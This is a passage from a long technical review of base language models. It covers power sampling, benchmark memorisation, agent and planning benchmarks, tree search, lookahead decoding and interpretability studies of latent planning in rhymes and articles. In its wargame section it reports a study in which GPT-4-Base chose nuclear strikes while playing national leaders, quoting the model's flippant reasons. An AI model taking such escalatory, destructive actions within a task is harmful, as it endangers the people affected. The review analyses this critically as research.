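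Talwar and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce the power distribution directly, which should have shown what the samplers were missing. They report no score for this model, which collapsed into very short completions because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. A ten-token reply whose tokens have probability 0.5 each is about 4,700 times as likely as a 300-token solution whose tokens have probability 0.95 each. With α = 4, it becomes about 500 trillion times as likely. The same training worked on the tuned version of the model, perhaps because tuning had taught it how long an answer should be. That version scored 78.4% on MATH-500 after the training, compared with 76.9% using Power-SMC.

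The samplers seem to work for base models partly because they don't sample exactly from their target distribution. If they did, they might often return completions only a few words long.

### When likely answers are right

Sharpening can only help if likely answers tend to be correct. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, make this exact. If P(α) is the chance of a correct answer to one particular problem, then

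dP/dα = Cov(correct, log p(x))

The right-hand side is the covariance between being correct and being likely, among completions sampled with exponent α. Raising α therefore helps if likelier completions are more often correct, hurts if they are more often wrong, and makes no difference if likelihood is unrelated to correctness.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, sampled 32 answers to each question from Qwen3 models and measured the correlation between an answer's likelihood and its correctness. The correlation was centred on zero on five of their six tests and was positive on average only on MATH-500. Across all their models and tests, no sampling method reliably beat low-temperature sampling.

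Comparing answers to different questions can hide this. Zenn and Geiping found that high-likelihood answers often come from questions the model gets right. That helps in deciding which questions to trust the model on, but a sampler has to choose among answers to the same question.

The best exponent also varies between problems. Xiao and colleagues tried five exponents on 20 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One problem had its best result at α = 16, while another already reached 100% at α = 2. Using α = 4 throughout scored 17 percentage points lower on average than using the best exponent for each problem. Some of that gap is probably luck, since they picked the best exponents after seeing the results.

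Their adaptive method generates a batch of answers and checks whether the more common ones are also the likelier ones. It raises the exponent α if they are and lowers it if they aren't. The method reached 81.4% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that score comes from a majority vote over several completions, while the power-sampling scores listed beside it are for single completions. Ji and colleagues had already got 78.9% with a plain majority vote over 16 completions, so the adaptive exponent may account for only a small part of the gain.

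### Had the models seen the test?

A memorised solution is both likely and correct, so memorisation would produce the link between likelihood and correctness that sharpening needs. There is good evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had memorised much of MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue. The "completed" column gives the share of problems where the model reproduced the missing 40% word for word, and the "answered" column gives the share it answered correctly. The version of LiveMathBench used here was released in May 2025, after the models.

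| Model | MATH-500: completed | MATH-500: answered | LiveMathBench: completed | LiveMathBench: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A model that answers half the problems without seeing the whole question must be recalling many of them. The general model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems word for word, so both Qwen models in Karan and Du's table are affected. Memorisation may also partly explain why the Qwen2.5-Math models did best with the bare question, the format most like the text they had memorised.

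Power sampling still brought out correct solutions that the same model often missed with plain sampling, which solved only half the problems. But the model may have memorised those solutions. In Ji and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-Math-7B, another base model, gained much less on MATH-500, rising from 36.2% with plain sampling to 42.4% with Karan and Du's sampler. That is consistent with memorisation, although the models differ in other ways and nobody in these studies checked what DeepSeek's model had memorised. The gains on HumanEval need to be explained or checked separately. That test dates from 2021, and its problems may also have been in the training data.

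Testing power sampling on new problems would settle much of this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* includes a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length, which no model can have memorised. If power sampling helped as much on those as on MATH-500, recall could not be the main reason it helps.

### More right answers, worse votes

A majority vote beats single samples when the right answer can be reached in many ways and the wrong answers are scattered. Sharpening can destroy that advantage. Suppose that ab in the first example is a wrong answer, while ba, bb and bc are three routes to the right one. With plain sampling, the right answer has 60% of the probability and wins a majority vote over many samples. The power distribution reduces its share to 43% with α = 2 and to 16% with α = 4. Low temperature raises it to 69% and 84% for the same values of α.

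Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, looked for this effect in practice. They took eight completions per problem and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each completion by p(x)^(α−1), which makes the vote approximate the power distribution. With α = 4, the weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The largest fall was on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, from 34.1% to 15.7%, which was below the 21.5% scored by a single completion.

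This is partly because the weights become so extreme. If one completion is 150 times as likely as another, which is a small gap for texts of this length, cubing the likelihoods makes its vote count about 3.4 million times as much, so that one completion decides the result. The gaps also vary from problem to problem, so the same exponent can barely affect one vote and completely distort the next.

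The title of their paper refers to the finding that weighting can increase the right answer's share while putting it behind a wrong answer. In one typical case, weighting raised the right answer's average share from 43.3% to 46.4%, but turned its average lead of 13.2 points over the strongest wrong answer into a deficit of 7.2 points. This can happen when sharpening concentrates the share held by several wrong answers on one of them. For example, a right answer with 40% beats three wrong ones with 20% each, but it loses if it rises to 43% while a single wrong answer takes the other 57%.

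Yang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by weighting completions by rank instead of raw likelihood and limiting how much the top ones could gain. This raised the result from 15.7% to 33.1%, still slightly below the equal vote. The three models they tested were not plain base models and answered in chat formats, so the effects may differ in size for base models, although the arithmetic applies to any model.

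### Likely text and plans

Karan and Du write that power sampling has an "implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens". Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model adding 2 and 2. The model starts with PLAN 40% of the time and GUESS 60%. PLAN leads to a calculation and then to the right answer 95% of the time, while GUESS leads to the right answer 55% of the time. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling produces PLAN only 16% of the time, while sampling from the power distribution produces it 55% of the time.

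The power distribution favors PLAN here because almost all of PLAN's probability is in one completion, not because PLAN leads to the right answer. Suppose PLAN always led to the right answer, but through five equally likely completions. Each would have a probability of 0.08, and PLAN's probability under the power distribution would be only about 1%, even though planning would be more reliable than before.

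Looking ahead to likely text is therefore different from looking ahead to a goal, which doesn't appear in p(x)^α. In mathematics the two can coincide, because a sound solution often makes its own next line predictable. But a practical problem such as the one at Orrin usually has several workable solutions, each of which can be written in many ways. If a is the van arriving on Thursday as usual, with one obvious way to continue, and b is Ilse thinking of the boat, with three ways to get across, then the numbers from the first example apply. In 57% of samples from the power distribution, the van would arrive as usual even though the bridge is missing.

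There is a better argument that this kind of sampling helps with follow-through. Once Ilse has said she will row across on Thursday, a passage in which she unties the boat should be more likely than one in which the van arrives, provided the plan still influences the model's predictions. A sampler that compares whole completions would then favour stories that keep to their plans. Karan and Du's sampler can also go back and rewrite a passage from before the mistake, which ordinary sampling never does.

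But other things, such as ending early and repetition, raise a story's likelihood far more than consistency does. If a story falls into a loop and each repeated token has a probability of 0.99, another 100 tokens of the loop have a combined probability of 0.37. For 100 tokens of new prose at 0.5 each, the combined probability is less than one in 10³⁰. Zenn and Geiping cite earlier studies in which beam search, a search for the most likely text, often returned repetitive text and got worse as the search widened. The 2023 dialogue about the lawsuit ended in a loop like this, and a sampler that looked for likely text might have reached it sooner.

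Likely text isn't always bad outside mathematics. Karan and Du also tested general requests, such as writing a film review, using AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares each response with one of its own. Qwen2.5-7B won 7.1% of the comparisons with plain sampling, 5.3% at low temperature and 8.6% with power sampling. For this test they drafted at a higher temperature of 0.5 because it gave better results. Power sampling's gain over plain sampling was only about a dozen of the 805 requests, and a helpful reply to a request is very different from a story in which a character makes a plan and keeps to it.

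Zenn and Geiping's covariance rule holds for any feature of a text, not just correctness, so sharpening would make follow-through more common in such a story only if the likelier versions already contain more of it. A researcher could check this with little compute by sampling a few hundred continuations of Ilse's story at a temperature of 1, all of the same length so that shorter ones don't rank as likelier just for being short. Readers would then score them on the four-step scale without seeing the likelihoods. If follow-through were no more common among the likelier stories, there would be little reason to spend the extra compute on power sampling.

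## How base models do on planning tasks

Plans are harder to score than answers to mathematics problems, which are usually short and can be checked by a program. Researchers who test planning in base models therefore often do part of the planning for the model. They may give it a list of plans to choose from, write the early steps themselves, or have a program keep track of the rules and explore the alternatives. How much credit the model deserves for a result depends on which parts of the planning were left to it.

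### Picking a plan from a list

An agent is a model that works in repeated steps, such as running a command or searching the web, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, judged that base models can't do such work from start to finish. They instead collected records of successful work by people and agents, and turned them into 5,982 questions. About a third of these ask for a plan:

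| Planning question | Number | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Which plan will get this software installed? | 437 | The right plan with steps reordered, removed or added |
| What should the agent do next to fix this bug? | 243 | Steps the agent took later in the same record |
| What should the agent do next in this web search? | 1,031 | Five missteps written by a language model |
| Which outline suits this research report? | 298 | The right outline with parts swapped, removed or added |

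Action questions ask for the next command, the final answer, or the best of four finished reports. Atomic-ability questions test single skills, such as finding the faulty lines of code or recognising which claims a web page supports. Most prompts are few-shot, with three solved questions as examples. The multiple-choice prompts end with an opening bracket, so the next token is likely to be the letter of an option.

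One record starts with the question of which agrarian university the winner of Abkhazia's 2025 presidential election attended. The agent searches for the winner and finds that it was Badra Gunba. The right next step is to search for Gunba's education. Under the benchmark's rules, the wrong options could include ending the task, searching again for the winner, or opening a page about the vote count. The same record provides an action question. After the second search, some results mention Abkhazian State University and others mention an agrarian university in Saratov, and the model has to write "Saratov State Agrarian University".

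These are some of the planning scores, in per cent. Guessing would score about 17% on the next search step and 14% on the report outline.

| Base model | Setup plan | Next step in a bug fix | Next search step (English) | Report outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 14.2 | 30.5 | 41.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5 | 27.2 | 53.1 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 42.0 | 72.5 | 56.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.2 | 60.9 | 81.6 | 86.2 |
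| GLM-4.5 | 78.5 | 33.7 | 85.5 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.2 | 58.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.0 | 52.3 | 86.6 | 79.2 |

Qin and colleagues conclude from the jump between the two small Qwen models that these abilities emerge at a critical size, though they also point to training data. Training data seems the better explanation, because size alone can't explain why Llama3.2-3B did much worse on setup plans than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Some developers now include a great deal of planning data in pre-training. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a two-billion-parameter model whose pre-training included 200 billion tokens of agents' records, some with labelled sections for analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary. Such a model may score well on planning because it has practised on records much like the ones in the test.

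### What a right choice shows

Picking the right plan shows only that a model ranked it above some worse ones, not that the model would have thought of it. Some of the wrong options are also easy to reject. For example, a plan that ends the task before anyone has answered the question looks wrong whatever the question is.

Scores fall when the wrong options are real attempts that failed. In one set of APTBench questions, the model must pick which of several code changes fixes a bug, and the wrong options are failed fixes written by language models. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 44% on these and Seed-OSS-36B scored 35%, although both had picked the right setup plan about 90% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a plausible bad plan is probably much harder to reject than a good plan with a step missing.

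Writing the next step is harder still. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the exact next setup command in 42% of cases. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. In one published example, the plan says only to install the required software, and the previous commands have installed two packages, omegaconf and PyYAML. The only accepted answer is to install a third package called requests, although nothing in the question points to it.

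Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, also found faults in the multiple-choice questions. They ran an automated review of 1,682 of the software questions and classed 43.2% as invalid, including a third of those about the next step in a bug fix. In one of these, two options are identical, "I need to run the script again," but only one counts as right. Yu and colleagues were presenting a rival test, but an example like this is easy to verify.

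APTBench scores still predict which base models will make good agents. Yu and colleagues compared ten base models' scores with their tuned counterparts' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that show whether a fix works. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score of the base model | Rank correlation with the tuned model's bug fixing |
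|---|---|
| APTBench, software questions | 0.88 |
| APTBench, web research questions | 0.90 |
| Setup plans only | 0.82 |
| Next step in a bug fix only | 0.81 |
| Report outlines only | 0.49 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −0.39 |

With only ten models, small differences between these figures mean little. But scores on web research questions predicted bug-fixing performance as well as scores on software questions did. This suggests that APTBench mostly measures something general, such as a model's overall strength or how many agent records it saw in training, rather than skill at one type of plan.

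### Twenty steps in a row

Every APTBench question about a next step supplies a correct record up to that point. An agent working alone has to build on its own earlier steps. If it gets each step right with probability r, and one wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = rⁿ

A hypothetical model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps. For a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time. If the model notices and repairs half its errors, its effective error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and its chance rises to 60%. A base model may do worse than the formula predicts, because a mistake in the text is evidence that the document records a poor agent, which makes further mistakes more likely. The same arithmetic applies to characters who drop their plans, since a story may need only one good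 sentence to state a plan, but the model could drop it in any later passage.

Yu and colleagues had six base models attempt SWE-bench Verified alone, starting from the bug report. They also gave base models a head start, using successful repairs by trained agents. They reran the tests after code changes in these repairs to find the first step that made the tests pass. The base model received everything before that step and had three steps to finish the repair.

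| Base model | Alone, one try | With the earlier steps, at least one success in 8 | Tuned counterpart, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 68.4% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 63.3% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0% | 58.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0% | 41.8% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0% | 18.4% | 38.8% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the head-start test allowed eight tries and used only 98 bugs. Even so, five of these models could often write the final repair with a head start but never completed a job alone. The trained agent contributed much to those repairs, since it had already found the problem, and the prompt told the base model that the investigation was over. With a head start, the ten base models averaged 14.7% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with original tasks, compared with 48.5% on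 SWE-bench Verified.

Base models working alone failed largely because of formatting. An agent has to write each action in a form that a program can read, but a base model tends to continue the transcript instead. In one test, the prompt ended with a label announcing an action, and 47.9% of one model's completions continued in prose. Over half of those invented a command's result or a message from the user. When Yu and colleagues also supplied the opening characters of the action, the share of readable actions rose from 27% to 50%. Even at 80%, the highest rate they report, the chance of 20 readable actions in a row would be about 1%. They suspect that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did better because its training had made it familiar with the format, not because it was better at coding.

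They also tried having the base model write a short plan before each action. This cut the share of readable actions from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more text to continue instead of acting. Writing a plan can therefore make a model less likely to follow through, at least if it treats the whole exchange as a document. They didn't report whether the remaining readable actions were better.

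### Searching over steps

One remedy for compounding errors is to explore several next steps, see where each leads, and go back when a path fails. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaMA base models. Its main planning test was Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build specified stacks.

Take an invented problem in which a red, a blue and an orange block all stand on the table. The goal is to have red on blue and orange on red. A hasty planner might start with the orange block:

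1. Pick up orange.
2. Stack orange on red.

This meets one of the two conditions, but the red block can no longer move because the orange one is on top of it. A planner that starts with red has no such trouble:

1. Pick up red.
2. Stack red on blue.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

After two moves the plans look equally good, since each has met one condition. Only looking further ahead separates them.

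Hao and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each node is an arrangement of blocks and each branch is a move, and it repeats four operations:

1. **Selection.** Start from the opening arrangement and follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Add the possible next moves. The language model predicts the arrangement that each one produces.
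3. **Simulation.** Keep choosing the best-looking move until the goal or a depth limit.
4. **Back-propagation.** Use the rewards along this path to update the value of every move on it.

The selection rule picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q is the expected reward for making move a from arrangement s, N(s) counts visits to that arrangement, N(s, a) counts visits to the arrangement the move produces, and w sets how much extra weight rarely tried moves get. Suppose the search has visited the opening arrangement six times. It has tried "pick up orange" four times, with Q = 1.0, and "pick up red" once, with Q = 0.8. With w = 1, orange scores 1.0 + 0.67 = 1.67 and red scores 0.8 + 1.34 = 2.14, so the search tries red next. Once it reaches the finished stack, it passes a very large reward back to "pick up red" and returns that path as the answer.

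The LLaMA-33B results come from an early model and are mainly of historical interest. Hao and colleagues grouped the problems by the smallest number of moves that solves them.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B writes one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B writes ten plans, at least one correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Search, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| Search, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
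| GPT-4 (tuned) writes one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Checking and choosing after every move helped far more than checking ten finished plans, which helped very little. Results for the larger Llama-2 70B also show how errors build up. When its worked examples had the same number of moves as the problem, it solved 49% of the two-move problems without search, which corresponds to about 70% reliability per move. At that rate it would solve 24% of four-move problems, 12% of six-move ones and 6% of eight-move ones. It solved 18%, 6% and 1%, so its reliability per move was lower on longer problems. With ten rounds of search, its score on twelve-move problems rose from zero to 32%.

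### The model's share and the program's

The program did a large part of the planning in Blocksworld, but it could do much less in the mathematics problems that Hao and colleagues also tested.

| Job | Blocksworld | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| List the possible next steps | Program, from the rules | Model |
| Predict the result of a step | Model | Model |
| Judge the step | Model's probability for the move, plus a count of goal conditions met | Model |
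| Decide which path to explore | Program | Program |

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, says that the language model generates the reward for each step. This description is more accurate for the math tasks than for Blocksworld, where half of the reward comes from comparing the blocks with the goal.

Hao and colleagues tested the search with and without each part of the Blocksworld reward, the model's probability and the goal count. The search succeeded 88% of the time with both, 46% with the model's probability alone, 21% with the goal count alone, and 2% with neither.

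These percentages measure how much guidance helps when the search is short. They don't show that the problems need a language model. Hao and colleagues count up to 5⁶, or 15,625, six-move paths, and a conventional program that knows the rules could try them all almost instantly.

On GSM8K, where the model had to propose the steps and judge them itself, the advantage of search was much smaller. LLaMA-33B scored 29.4% with one written solution, 46.8% with a majority vote over ten, and 48.6% with ten rounds of search. Planning how to get insulin to Orrin is more like GSM8K, because no program can list everything Ilse might do or confirm that a boat will reach the far bank. Search would therefore depend on the base model's own judgement at every step.

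A theoretical result suggests that search can help by joining paths that a model has only seen separately. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat planning as finding a path through a network of points. They prove that, if a model's prediction depends only on the current point and the goal, training on example paths makes it predict each next point as often as that point followed the same current point and goal in the examples. Suppose the examples include a path from A to B and another from B to C, but none that passes through A on the way to C. The model then gets no information from training about what to do at A when the goal is C. A search program can find the route by trying B and continuing from there. The experiments used a tiny single-layer transformer, and large models may well learn to join paths that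 this one couldn't.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Tree search takes a lot of compute and requires backtracking, and an agent that has already salted a steak can't backtrack. *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a kitchen task to show what goes wrong without foresight. An agent told to put salt on a steak sees a spice bottle on the shelf. The natural continuation is to pick up the bottle and shake it over the steak, even though the instruction asked for salt.

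Their method, Predictive-Decoding, makes one decision at a time:

1. Draft several continuations, each a few steps long.
2. Give each draft a weight of exp(P/τ), where P is the model's probability for the draft and τ controls how strongly the choice favours likely drafts.
3. Pick one draft at random according to the weights.
4. Keep only its first step, then start again from there.

If two drafts have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and τ is 0.1, the method picks the likelier one 88% of the time. Like power sampling, it favors steps that lead to likely text, but it fixes each step before generating the next.

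Ma and colleagues measured how often ordinary step-by-step generation misses a noticeably more likely completion. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, this happened in 76.5% of wrong solutions and 57.3% of correct ones. They also found that the model gave the first wrong step in a solution about the same score as a correct step. The mistake became easy to detect only after a few more steps, which is a good reason to look ahead before committing to a step.

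| Model and task | Ordinary generation | Predictive-Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 29.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, household tasks in a text game | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, formal planning puzzles | 35.0% | 38.3% |

The household result is impressive, though it took about 52 times as much computation. On GSM8K, a simple majority vote over eight ordinary solutions did better than looking ahead, scoring 80.9% with little more than a third of the computation. Voting doesn't suit plans, however, so looking ahead is more promising for planning than you would expect from the mathematics scores, provided that likely continuations are also good ones.

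When Ma and colleagues replaced the model's own probability with scores from a separate model trained to judge mathematical steps, the GSM8K result rose further, to 89.9%, though much of that gain came from the separate model.

### GPT-4-Base at war

All these tests had a definition of success set in advance. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave models a more open-ended task. Each model played the leaders of eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. On each turn it wrote out its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to launching a full nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences. Four of the five models were tuned, and the fifth was GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 before tuning.

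All five models tended to escalate, but GPT-4-Base was the least predictable and made the most severe choices, including nuclear strikes. One reason it gave for a nuclear attack was that many countries have nuclear weapons, followed by "We have it! Let's use it." Another was "I just want to have peace in the world." In one case it wrote out the opening text of *Star Wars* instead of a reason.

These reasons are not good evidence of the model's goals, since it may have been continuing a thriller or a satire, as the *Star Wars* text suggests. The quoted reasons also don't amount to planning. Peace is given as the aim of a nuclear attack, with no explanation of how the attack would bring it about.

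GPT-4-Base's behaviour is also hard to summarise because it varies between runs. Rivera and colleagues ran each scenario ten times per model. If a model launches a nuclear strike in 10% of runs on average, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten runs will include one.

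## Whether the model plans before it writes

The plans discussed so far appear in the text, where the model writes them out or picks them from a list. A model could also do latent planning, which happens inside the network. If base models do this, a good prompt can draw on that planning as well as the written text. Otherwise, the model has to work out every plan in the text, one token at a time.

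### Predicting a later word is not enough

A model's layers represent each token of a text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict from these activations what the main model will write later. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes probes that used the prompt's activations to predict features of the whole response, such as its length or the choice of character in a story. The probes worked on both base and tuned models, but better on tuned ones. The paper treats the probes' success as evidence of planning.

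Hanna and Ameisen disagree in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, arguing that a probe could predict many of a model's future tokens without any planning, for example when the model always writes the same word or counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They also repeated one of the earlier tests, in which a model reads the first sentence of a children's story and adds a sentence that introduces an animal. For Llama-3-8B, the probe predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, which the probe had used to predict the animal, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the second animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The information the probe found therefore had little influence on the animal, although this swap would miss a choice spread over several tokens.

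A probe can predict later words even when the model hasn't planned them, because what the model computes to predict the next word often helps with later words too. Once Ilse has run down to the jetty, a probe could guess that a boat is coming, whether or not the model has planned one. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this explanation the breadcrumbs hypothesis and contrasts it with pre-caching, in which a model computes something now for the sake of later tokens. The paper found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that pre-cached features in Gemma 2 contributed less to predicting the next few tokens than directly useful features did.

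### Planning for "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen count an internal representation of a later word as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word at least two tokens later and to write a lead-up that suits it. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be only forward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

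Their main example meets both conditions. The prompt contains one finished sentence, about a biologist, and then "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. If an article and then a noun are certain to come next, the right probability for "an" is

p(an) = Σ p(w)

where the sum runs over every noun w that takes "an". Suppose the noun would be "accountant" 70% of the time, "auditor" 5% and "bookkeeper" 25%. Then "an" should have a probability of 75%. Ordinary next-token training rewards a model for getting this right, so a base model has a reason to learn this much planning even though nobody trains it to plan.

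Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the models using transcoders, which are extra networks that break activations down into features. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". These features activated others that promote "an", and the model wrote "an".

The researchers then changed the noun's features to see whether the article changed too. Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely on prompts where a model had chosen correctly, and multiplying them by five made it more likely on prompts where the model had failed. Both changes had almost no effect unless the correct article was "an", probably because "a" is the usual article and needs no plan. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. The effects were also much weaker when the model's other features were held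 fixed, so a planned noun such as "accountant" influences the article largely through intermediate features.

The second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", is better evidence of planning because the model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. When it writes "an accountant", the model could more plausibly be treating the phrase as one long word.

### Model size and base models

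This ability grew with model size. Of the 458 article prompts, 105 needed "an". The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", those with 4 and 8 billion did better, and the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of the "an" prompts right. On the dogs task, models below 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write "is", while larger ones always succeeded. The small models could do the subtraction, but the answer didn't influence the verb before it, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

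All of those models were tuned, but Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in an appendix. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the base models were slightly better than the tuned ones at writing "an". On the dogs task, the base models also got the number right, but only the tuned models became reliable at writing "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles pre-training text, while arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning. This comparison covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether base models use the same internal features as the tuned ones.

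### Rhymes found at the last moment

A rhyming couplet allows more room for planning, because a poet who knows the last word can build the whole line around it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the tuned models 985 newly generated first lines to complete, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When it wrote the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", its features showed little planning at the start of the second line. Halfway through that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active, and the model drew the rhyme sound from the first line. The correct form is "lay", and "laid" is the kind of error you would expect if the rhyme was found late.

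They tested this by weakening the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To check for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original, then had the model finish each one while still steering it to the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about as often from either line, so the new line led up to the rhyme no better than the original did.

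Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in the middle of unrelated children's stories, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes added a whole fitting phrase. But only 10% of its outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and changed the words before it to fit.

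### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 11 base models, their tuned versions and a tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their method is simpler. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they average a model's activations over first lines that end in each sound and compute

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

They add this vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the tuned Gemma2-9B normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the vector added, it preferred "sun and rain" after "enduring", so the words before the rhyme changed too.

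To test whether the words leading up to a rhyme suit it, they removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every" on its own. Every model returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new sound about as often as ordinary lines led to the old one. Questions gave a similar result. For example, steering from "elephant" to "whale" at the end of a question also changed the article from "an" to "a". This kind of shift appeared in all 23 models.

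In one example from Maar and colleagues, the steering vector must have changed the answer Gemma3-27B planned as well as the word before it. The question was how many of 7 keys are left after 4 go missing. Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The word "is" alone doesn't explain the "1", because the model never wrote "1" when they put "is" into the prompt instead of steering. This was one of the strongest cases, and steering rarely changed the number in the test as a whole.

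Steering to a particular word was also harder than steering to a sound. Steering between "light" and "night" changed the chance of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2-9B and 50% in Gemma3-27B.

The tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and generally scored higher on planning. But planning scores tend to rise with rhyming ability, so better rhyming may explain some of the difference.

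### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where a model stores an upcoming rhyme. They swapped activations between two runs of the same model, one with a first line ending in "fright" and one with a first line ending in "fear". After a successful swap, the second line of the "fright" couplet ended in "someone would appear", to rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often swapping the activations at all layers for one token changed the rhyme.

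| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could predict the rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored there. In that model, five attention heads, which carry information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of the effect. The other models drew on the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line. They are the clearest case of a probe finding information that a model doesn't use. Ma and Rui don't specify whether their models were base or tuned, so their results don't help compare the two.

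### Competing plans in a base model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test to compare the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. A feature counts as a plan only if it points to a particular future token. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the text.

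Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended in "a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the model's features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit". Given the same prompt, the tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote a line ending in "a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed the test for planning. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation because the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

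They also examined 60 short programming tasks that the tuned model could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and they left the rest unclassified. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

One of the tasks that involved planning was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both models had features for the 2 in (n + 2) before they wrote the first bracket. The base model also had features for a minus sign, which led it to write a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed those features, it wrote the correct one. In another task, which required sorting digits, the tuned model was planning to write "sort" and the base model "max".

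The paper concludes that tuning refines planning that already exists in the base model. The two examples support this, but the scores are weaker evidence. There were only 24 tasks, the planned ones may have been harder, and the tuned model was certain to get a perfect score because only tasks it could solve were chosen.

### Why the verdicts differ

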